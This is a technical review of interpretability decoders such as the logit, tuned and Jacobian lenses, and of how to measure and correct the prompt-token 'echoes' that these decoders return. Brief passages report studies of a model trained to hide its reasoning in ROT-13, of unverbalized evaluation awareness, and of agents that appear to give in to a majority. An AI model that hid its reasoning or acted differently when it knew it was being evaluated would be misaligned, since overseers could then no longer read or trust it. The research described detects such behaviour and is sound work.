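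The editing experiment gives evidence that the model uses the information $L_p$ decodes. Feucht and colleagues worked backwards through a simplified version of $L_p$ to find the direction that the selected heads turn into a given word. They subtracted the direction for an object in the picture from the image states and added the direction for another object. After one such edit, Qwen3-VL-2B described an ant as an iPod resting on a plant stem. Across 256 images, these edits worked better than edits along the unembedding vectors, though the new object's direction had to be stronger than the one it replaced.

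None of this measures echoes of text tokens, but there is a hint that the heads may work similarly on text. Earlier work found 11 heads in Qwen3-1.7B that select items from lists, and six of them are among the top 10% in the vision-language model built on it. We would expect about one by chance.

### Copies that a later head cancels

Attention heads can also lower the score of a token that earlier layers have copied from the prompt. Given "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers of GPT-2 Small predict "love". Head 7 in layer 10 then attends to "love" in the prompt and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. *Copy Suppression* identifies suppressing copied tokens as this head's main role across ordinary web text.

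The study examined what the head writes when it attends to a single token with no other context. Let $W_E$ be the embedding matrix and $\mathrm{MLP}_0$ the first feed-forward network, which rewrites each token's identity. In the study's notation, where the unembedding multiplies from the left, the scores that the head adds are

$$W_U\,W_O W_V\,\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E).$$

Each column gives the effect of attending to one token, and the diagonal entry is the effect on that token's own score. A copying head should have large positive diagonal entries, but for this head, the diagonal entry is among the ten most negative in its column for 84.7% of the vocabulary. In a similar calculation for attention, for 95.7% of the vocabulary, a state predicting a token matches that token more strongly than any other.

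To test how much of the head's behaviour this explains, the researchers kept only the head's suppression of tokens the model was already predicting and replaced the rest with averages. They compared how much this changed the model's output with how much removing the head's direct effect changed it. The suppression mechanism accounted for 76.9% of that effect, measured by KL divergence. This is strong evidence for one head in a small model, but it doesn't show how often larger models cancel copied tokens.

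If a logit lens returns "love" just before layer 10, the echo is genuine even though the model doesn't output "love". The model has copied the word into its intermediate prediction, and the suppressing head uses that prediction to decide where to attend. A researcher who checked the echo only against the final output would wrongly dismiss it.

An attention-output lens on the suppressing head would rank "love" near the bottom, because the head subtracts it, and the top tokens may be unrelated. A search for prompt words should therefore include the lowest-ranked tokens. Summing the outputs of several heads can hide the copying completely. If one head adds 2 units of "love" and another subtracts 2, the sum contains none, although both heads have responded to the word.

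### Removing copying heads reduces echoes in the output

A language model sometimes answers a prompt by repeating it. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Okulska, Naskręcki and colleagues (2026) studied this behaviour in six instruction-tuned models with about 1 to 13 billion parameters. They tested whether particular attention heads cause the repetition, but they didn't decode any intermediate layers.

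They counted a response as an echo only if it began with at least the first 40% of the prompt's tokens. For the main test, they collected 768 prompts, half of them selected because at least one model had repeated them, and sampled 20 responses to each. They ran the models on repeated random text and ranked heads by how strongly each attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. They then set the outputs of the top 8 or top 16 heads to zero, or those of 16 random heads as a control. The table gives the percentage of responses that were echoes.

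| Model | No heads removed | Top 8 removed | Top 16 removed | 16 random removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n E4B | 4.97 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 4.65 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 1.97 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

Removing the candidate induction heads lowered the echo rate far more than removing random heads in every model. The result is clearest in Gemma, where removing eight candidate heads reduced the number of echoes from 764 to 1, while removing 16 random heads reduced it only to 715. In Llama, removing random heads more than halved the rate, so general damage may account for part of the drop from removing the candidate heads. The Qwen figures are based on only ten echoes.

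A second experiment tested continuing an echo separately from starting one. Okulska and colleagues took 128 prompts that hadn't produced echoes in screening and forced each answer to begin with the prompt's first few tokens. Gemma went on to echo the prompt in 16.1% of responses with two forced tokens and 39.9% with five. Qwen's rate rose from 12.7% to 39.8%. This fits an induction mechanism, which needs an earlier match before it can copy what came next, but it doesn't explain why a model starts to repeat the prompt.

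Memorised training text may help to start the echoing. For OLMo, 32.6% of echoed prompts began with five words that also appear in its public instruction data, compared with 9.4% of other prompts. The difference was smaller for SmolLM2, at 26.3% and 18.0%. Okulska and colleagues acknowledge that five shared words are weak evidence of memorisation.

The ablation is a limited measure of copying, because a model that could no longer use its context at all would also stop echoing. Checking that the altered models still answer ordinary questions well would strengthen the result. The ranking also measures where a head attends, not what it writes, so it could include heads that attend like induction heads but lower the copied token's score.

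Other heads may also compensate when a head is removed, which would make the measured effect too small. *Copy Suppression* reports that after three heads that copy a name were removed from GPT-2 Small, the suppressing heads had less to cancel and wrote less strongly against the name. In that task, two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the model's compensation.

### Does choosing copying heads build in the answer?

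If a researcher selects heads because they copy tokens and then builds a lens from their weights, the lens will tend to return copied tokens. Finding prompt words with that lens would therefore be weak evidence that the model copied them in a particular prompt.

The minimum control is a lens that sums the weights of an equal number of randomly chosen heads, applied to the same states. These heads should come from the same layers as the selected ones, because late heads may write in directions that the unembedding decodes more easily. The localisation test for VerbalLens includes a random sample of 10% of heads, though it isn't described as matched by layer. Summing all heads is a useful second comparison, but it isn't neutral because suppressive heads can cancel the copying heads in the sum.

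The concept and token lenses also act as controls for each other. Both come from 80 heads selected for copying, yet each works better on its own kind of analogy, so selection for copying alone can't explain the difference. For most analogies, except adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, one of the two lenses also works better than the sum of all heads.

To test claims about echoes, the researcher has to compare states whose token the model later copies with states whose token it never uses again. Comparing against a matched random lens isn't enough, because that lens might return fewer prompt words simply because its heads don't copy, which the selection already implied. If a token lens returns "Green" equally often for both kinds of state, it is decoding the word's identity and can't detect copying. Decoding the heads' actual outputs at the later position would be a better test, because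 these depend on where the heads attended.

Choosing heads by their effect on the output would avoid the need for a copying score. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, do this by removing many different groups of heads and fitting a linear regression that predicts the answer's score from which heads remain. Removing heads one at a time had shown little, since in 80% of cases in LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the score difference.

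The regression predicted the score well in all ten vision-language models tested, explaining over 77% of its variance on average. Applied to text, it should give a negative coefficient to a head that suppresses the answer, so a researcher could tell copying heads from suppressing heads. But it would also favour heads whose copied tokens reach the output, and might leave out a head that copies a word the model never outputs.

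## How can echo rates be compared fairly across decoders, and what do existing comparisons show?

A fair comparison runs every decoder on the same hidden states and subtracts the prompt matches each would get by chance. No study on arXiv appears to report such rates for all the main decoders, so nobody can yet rank them by how much they echo. Existing comparisons mostly measure how often a decoder finds one chosen word, without counting any prompt words that appear beside it.

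### An echo rate corrected for chance

Take $N$ hidden states from one layer, each from a different prompt. For state $i$, let $D_i$ be the decoder's top $k$ tokens, $P_i$ the prompt tokens up to and including the position being read, and $U_i$ the tokens of an unrelated prompt of equal length. The echo rate is

$$E=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbf 1[D_i\cap P_i\neq\emptyset]-\mathbf 1[D_i\cap U_i\neq\emptyset]\Big),$$

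where each bracket equals 1 if the two sets share a token and 0 otherwise. Prompt tokens after position $i$ don't count, because attention only reaches backwards and a match with them is a prediction.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that decoder A returns a token from the prompt in 30% of readings and a token from an unrelated prompt in 12%. For decoder B, the figures are 15% and 2%. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives echo rates of 18 percentage points for A and 13 for B. A's raw rate is twice B's, but much of the difference comes from words that A returns regardless of the prompt.

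Subtracting the chance rate slightly understates echoes in a decoder with many chance matches, because a reading can contain both a real echo and a chance match. If a share $e$ of readings contain a real echo and chance matches occur independently with probability $c$, the raw rate is $e+(1-e)c$. Solving for $e$ gives about 20% for A and 13% for B.

The precision of the comparison also depends on the number of prompts. If all the matches are independent, the 5-point gap between A and B has a standard error of about 7 points with 100 prompts and 2 points with 1,000. Neighbouring positions in one prompt tend to give similar readings, so adding positions reduces the error less than adding prompts.

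The closest published measure comes from *Silent Dissent* (2026), which tests whether AI agents that give in to a majority still represent their original premise. It uses the logit lens and the Jacobian lens to look for an entity linked to that premise. The score is how often the entity ranks in the top 100 tokens, minus how often a control entity does, averaged over layers chosen in advance. Subtracting the control rate corrects for chance, but the score tracks chosen entities instead of every prompt token.

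### Counting each kind of echo

Researchers should report separate rates for current-token echoes and context echoes because the two have different causes. For current-token echoes, they should compare the reading with the token at that position and use the token at the same position in the unrelated prompt as the control. For context echoes, they should compare the reading only with earlier tokens.

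Some tokens fit both descriptions. In "Mr Green called. Please ring Mr", the current token is "Mr", which also appears at the start. The researcher could count such cases separately or avoid prompts with repeated words. It also helps to record whether the echoed token is the model's own top prediction, as "Green" should be here.

Target-prompt echoes need a different baseline, which is how often the same word appears when the target prompt doesn't contain it.

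### Common words and word fragments

Common words raise both the raw rate and the chance rate, which makes the difference between them noisier. *Silent Dissent* therefore ignores stop words and words of fewer than three letters. That rule suits context echoes, but for current-token echoes it would discard every position that holds a word like "into", and echoes may behave differently there. Reporting current-token rates both with and without common words would keep those positions in the comparison.

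Word fragments can make a correct reading look like an echo. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a transcript involving blackmail, a word that Claude's tokenizer splits. The Jacobian lens can only return single tokens, so its top entries included "black" and "ext". If the prompt had also mentioned a black car, a simple count would have recorded "black" as a context echo. Gurnee and colleagues also built a "template lens", which has one direction for each of about 12,700 whole words, and it returned "blackmail". They derive each direction from states just before the word would appear, so this lens may share the tuned lens's bias toward upcoming words.

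Matching only the first token of each word is simpler, but two words can begin with the same token. *Silent Dissent* removes tokens that two entities in an item share. The same matching rule, including how it treats capitals and leading spaces, should apply to the real prompt and the unrelated one.

### Decoders that write sentences

A decoder that writes 50 words has more chances to repeat the prompt than a lens that returns five tokens. Limiting both to the same number of distinct words makes the comparison fairer, but the echo rate still misses descriptions that restate the prompt in other words.

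Sampling settings can also affect echo rates. Okulska and colleagues found that, in most of their tests, small chat models repeated their prompts more often at temperatures of 0 or 0.3 than at 1. They studied ordinary answers, but a decoder that is itself a language model could behave similarly, so its temperature should stay fixed across comparisons.

Some studies use another language model to interpret the decoded tokens, and that model can introduce words of its own. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested DeepSeek V3 on sums that required adding a recalled number to one given in the prompt. The recalled number was among the top two decoded numbers in 84.8% of 3,239 examples. When a Claude Sonnet model was given the top 50 tokens and allowed two guesses, one of them was correct in 94.3% of examples. Claude may have recognised the correct number lower in the list, or worked out which number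 would make sense. In an echo count, an interpreting model could similarly include prompt words that the decoder had ranked low.

When the decoder missed the recalled number, its top tokens often showed another number from the same sum, such as the one in the prompt. The addition requires that number, so this echo may well be genuine even though it is counted as a miss in the study.

Another way to compare a decoder that produces sentences with one that produces tokens is to give both the same classification task. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used an activation oracle and the Jacobian lens to predict whether a model would later emit a particular marker. On ordinary chat prompts, with both decoders reading the start of the assistant's turn, the lens scored an AUC of 0.821 with an extended word list and 0.676 with another readout, where 0.5 is chance.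 The oracle scored 0.562, and the same model without the oracle's training scored 0.431. The choice of word list therefore mattered as well as the choice of decoder. For echoes, the task could be to tell whether "Green" or "Brown" appeared in the source prompt, with the two names swapped in half the trials.

### Head outputs and full states

If a lens on a head's output returns fewer current tokens than the logit lens does on the residual stream, the cause may be that the head's output lacks the token's embedding, rather than the choice of decoder. To separate the two effects, a researcher can decode both vectors with the plain unembedding, then decode each with a lens trained for it. Only differences between decoders on the same vector can be attributed to the decoders.

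Reading many heads also gives many chances to match. If each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads had a 2% chance of returning a prompt token, at least one would do so at about 95% of positions. The same problem arises when a study counts a success at any layer or any token position. In all these cases, the control must get the same number of attempts.

Comparing the Jacobian lens and the logit lens at the last layer can catch coding errors. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the two must agree there because the Jacobian matrix is the identity. If their echo rates differ at that layer, they aren't processing the same input in the same way.

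### Separating the word from its meaning

A researcher can test whether a decoder returns a word or its meaning by replacing the word with a synonym. Suppose two prompts are identical except that one mentions a doctor and the other a physician. If the decoder returns "doctor" for the first and "physician" for the second, it follows the wording. If it returns "doctor" for both, it may have found the meaning, or it may favour the more common word. The researcher can check for that preference by testing whether the decoder also returns "doctor" for an unrelated prompt.

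The reverse test keeps the word and changes its meaning. *The Elephant in the Question* (Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro, 2026) applies this test to models that generate both text and images. Its decoder, V-Lens, inserts a text token's hidden state into a request for an image, much like a Patchscope that outputs a picture. The test uses pairs of questions whose descriptions end in the same word but refer to different objects. For example, two descriptions might end in "trunk", with one referring to an elephant and the other to a tree. A pair counted as a success only if both pictures showed the right object, so a decoder that always drew the same trunk would fail.

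The model Show-o2 succeeded on 8 of 30 pairs, compared with about 4 expected when Braun and colleagues randomly swapped the two labels. BAGEL succeeded on 2, with 1 expected. Words with two meanings, such as "seal", gave clearer results. All four models tested succeeded on 12.5 to 15 of 20 words, roughly twice the number expected by chance.

The same study also tested whether naming an object in the prompt makes it easier to decode. The original questions, such as which continent the biggest land animal lives on, describe an object without naming it, and a second version names the object first. Just before Show-o2's answer, the V-Lens drew the object at layer 24 for 11 of 15 original questions and 11 of 14 questions that named it. At the last word of the description, it drew the object at layer 20 for 11 of 15 and 4 of 14, respectively. Naming the object didn't make it easier to decode in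 either comparison, though the samples are small.

### Testing the decoder's own contribution

For decoders with a target prompt, researchers should keep the hidden state fixed and change only that prompt. If "hello" disappears from the output when "table" replaces it in the prompt's examples, the word came from the target prompt. If "Green" remains in the output under several target prompts, the hidden state is a more likely source.

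Replacing the hidden state gives the opposite test. A state from an unrelated prompt is a better control than a random vector because its size and outlier dimensions are typical of the model. The test also works for trained lenses. Decoding an average state with a tuned lens would show which words the lens returns when its input contains almost no specific information.

Braun and colleagues tested their drawing request without the hidden state by writing in only the word, such as "animal". The picture showed the unnamed object in 3% of test questions. With the hidden state, the V-Lens succeeded in 33%. Inserting an unchanged copy of the state worked in 25%, and applying the model's final normalisation first worked in 11%, so how a state enters the decoder also matters.

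*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) notes that a lens can't establish a causal mechanism by itself. To test for one, the researcher still has to remove the token's direction, as in amnesic probing.

The result depends on which direction is removed. Each lens has its own direction for "Green", and removing one that has little effect on the output could make a genuine echo look like an artifact. On two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues removed each lens's direction for the unstated intermediate word. Removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much, by KL divergence, as removing the logit or tuned lens's. A fair comparison of echoes should therefore remove the same direction for every decoder, such as the average difference between states with and without the token, and should also remove a random direction of the same size as a control.

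### Reasoning in code

A decoder that only repeated visible text could not return a word absent from that text. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) kept plain English words out of a model's written reasoning by fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model to reason in ROT-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "Albany" becomes "Nyonal". The model still received questions and gave answers in plain English.

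The model received 50 questions about the capital of the state where a famous person was born or died. While it wrote its encoded reasoning, the logit lens often returned the English version of the word the model was completing, most reliably around layer 58. For a question about the US president in 1905, the readings included "Roosevelt" and "Albany". Neither name was in the question, and both appeared in the reasoning only in encoded form.

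Fang and Marks didn't count prompt tokens, and a simple count would be misleading here. The readings also include "capital", "state" and "president", which appear in the question. But the model was writing those words in ROT-13 then, so the lens could have found them without the model copying them from the question. ROT-13 also leaves digits unchanged, so "190", the first part of "1905", appears as is in the encoded text. Separate rates for names not in the question, words in the question and digits would show how much each contributes.

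Their whole-transcript score has a better control. A small language model rewrote the decoded words as a readable paragraph, and a larger one rated its similarity to the real reasoning from 0 to 10. For comparison, the grader also rated transcripts from two randomly chosen prompts. All the questions ask for a state capital, so those transcripts share much of their wording, which the baseline accounts for.

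Keeping only the tokens that the lens scored above a threshold clearly improved the ratings. Such a filter would also change an echo rate, because the discarded readings may contain more or fewer prompt words than those kept. Researchers who filter readings should report the share they discard and apply a comparable filter to each decoder.

### Prompts in other languages

Wendler and colleagues found English words in Llama 2's middle layers during translation and copying. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) extended this work to whole sentences in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* They had each of four models generate 720 sentences and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each generated word appeared in the intermediate layers.

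In Mandarin, the lens returned English equivalents for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. At least in Llama and Aya, this happened more often for nouns and verbs than for words such as "the" and "of". In one French example, Llama generated "eau", "lac" and "soleil", while the lens returned "water", "lake" and "sun".

These readings aren't echoes of the text, because the English words don't appear in it. But some words are spelled the same in two languages, such as "water" in English and Dutch. A lens that returns "water" in a Dutch sentence may be showing the Dutch word or its English equivalent. Schut and colleagues mark such words separately. Mandarin has little of this ambiguity because it uses a different script.

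Schut and colleagues measured translations rather than prompt tokens, so their figures aren't echo rates, but they could provide half of a useful comparison. At each layer, a researcher could count how often a decoder returns the original word, such as "eau", which echoes the wording, and how often it returns the English equivalent, "water", which shows the meaning without an echo. The researcher could then subtract the matches with words from other sentences.

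Another experiment in the study suggests that the English representations affect what the model writes. Schut and colleagues added a vector for a chosen topic to the model's hidden states to make it write about that topic in French, German, Dutch or Mandarin. Vectors derived from English sentences generally worked better than ones from the output language. This intervention supports the lens readings, although it doesn't test each decoded word.

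### Three lenses on the same states

Braun and colleagues are among the few to have compared the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses directly. They tested all three on the questions with an unnamed object and counted a success if the first token of the object's name was among a lens's top ten tokens. The table gives the number of successes at the best layer and the best token position after the description.

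| Model | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 5 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| Show-o2 | 7 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| SenseNova-U1 | 13 of 14 | 6 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 | not tested |

In total, the logit lens found the object in 33 of 56 questions and the tuned lens in 20. On the three models with a Jacobian lens, that lens found 27 of 44 and the logit lens 25, a difference too small to show which is better. The tuned lens's lower count agrees with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that it tends to skip unstated intermediate words. However, Braun and colleagues fitted their tuned lenses on only 200 passages, far less text than Belrose and colleagues used, so insufficient training may explain some of the gap.

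The three text lenses almost never found the object at the description's last word, at the layer where the V-Lens inserts its states. The V-Lens drew the object from the same states in 38 of 56 questions, so a failure by all three text lenses doesn't show that a state lacks the information. But the image generator might have received only a description such as "biggest land animal" and resolved it to an elephant itself, as the later layers of a Patchscope can.

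Neither study counted prompt tokens, but Gurnee and colleagues measured how often two lenses gave the same top token on ordinary text. Two lenses that both return the current token at a position agree there, so their agreement rate limits how often they can echo it together. In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, agreement was near zero for every pair, so any two lenses returned the current token at the same position very rarely, if at all. One of the three could still have echoed often on its own.

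### Huginn: opposite readings from one state

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied Huginn-3.5B, a model that runs the same four blocks repeatedly before two final "coda" blocks produce its prediction. They decoded each hidden state with the logit lens and with a coda lens, which passes the state through the coda blocks first. They used 100 arithmetic problems with three one-digit numbers, such as (9 + 8) × 2, and ran the four blocks 16 times.

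After the fourth block, almost none of the logit lens's top five tokens were numbers or minus signs, while nearly all of the coda lens's were. After the first two blocks, the pattern reversed. For one state from the fourth block, the logit lens returned fragments and words such as "friendships", and the coda lens returned 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. Which lens appears to echo more can therefore depend on which block a researcher chooses.

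Lu and colleagues counted numbers without separating digits copied from the question from computed ones. Chance matches with the question would be very common. If a lens returned five different digits at random and the question contained three different digits, at least one would match in 92% of readings. The worked examples in the prompt add more digits that could match. The control should be another sum, because an unrelated prompt in ordinary prose would contain few digits and make chance matches look like real echoes.

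The coda lens can also create context echoes while it decodes. Its two blocks contain attention, and Lu and colleagues' formula applies them to the states at all positions, so an attention head in the coda could copy a digit from the question even if the state at the last position didn't contain that digit. Blocking attention to earlier positions during decoding would test this.

They also tracked the ranks of the intermediate result and the final answer on 67 sums that Huginn solved correctly, using "the" as a reference token. Both rose quickly in the ranking instead of one after the other. A digit that appeared in neither the question nor the calculation would have been a better reference, because any digit may rise when the model expects a number.

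### CODI: the training states decide the reading

CODI reasons in six hidden vectors instead of written steps. An informal experiment from 2026 applied the logit and tuned lenses to a CODI model based on Llama 3.2 1B. In its main example, a team of three recruits five members, then each member recruits two more. The logit lens returned the intermediate results 8 and 16. A tuned lens trained on the model's ordinary text positions also returned 10 at the first, third and fifth vectors.

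The experiment treats 10 as the final answer, but the correct total is 24, so the example can't show that the tuned lens found the correct solution. The lens may have correctly shown what CODI was about to output, or it may have returned a common number. The experiment also doesn't separate the prompt's own numbers from other readings, so it gives no echo rate.

The tuned lens's readings changed considerably with the states used to train its translators. Translators trained on the second, fourth and sixth vectors returned more words and line breaks. Those trained on the first, third and fifth returned only numbers, even at the position before the hidden reasoning began. On a prompt full of numbers, the translators that returned only numbers would produce many matches whether or not the state contained those numbers. Any echo rate for a tuned lens should therefore be reported with the positions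 used to train it.

### Likely errors of each decoder

In the table, false echoes are a decoder's likely artifacts, and missed echoes are genuine echoes it may fail to show. The entries describe these errors but do not give their rates. "Measured" means an experiment recorded the behaviour in at least one model. "Example" means the evidence is one or a few published readings. "Inferred" means the entry follows from how the decoder works.

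| Decoder | Likely false echo | Likely missed echo |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Leftover embedding of the current token (echo observed in BLOOM and OPT; lack of use inferred) | Token stored in directions that the unembedding scores weakly (inferred) |
| Tuned lens | Frequent words that also occur in the prompt (frequent words measured; false matches inferred) | Token that the model uses but doesn't output (inferred) |
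| Jacobian lens | Current word, because words often recur later in a text (inferred) | Tokens in early layers (noisy readings measured; missed echoes inferred); a number used in a sum (example) |
| Patchscope, token identity | Word or symbol from the target prompt (example) | Current token hidden by the next-token prediction in late layers (inferred) |
| Patchscope, entity description | Name supplied by the model's weights (inferred) | Token described instead of repeated (example) |
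| Decoders that write sentences | Wording taken from the question put to the decoder (example) | Prompt restated in other words (example) |
| Plain lens on one head's output | Weak copy that normalisation makes look strong (inferred) | Copied word that the head suppresses, which ranks near the bottom (suppression measured; missed echo inferred) |
| Trained lens on one head's output | Frequent prompt words such as "the" (example) | Copied word that doesn't reach the output (inferred) |
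| Summed weights of copying heads | Word that no head copied in that run (inferred) | Word carried by heads outside the selection (inferred) |

Running every decoder on both OPT 125M and GPT-2 Small would replace some of the inferred entries with measurements. The logit lens gives very different results for the current token in these two model families, so if another decoder echoes that token equally in both, the echo probably comes from the decoder.
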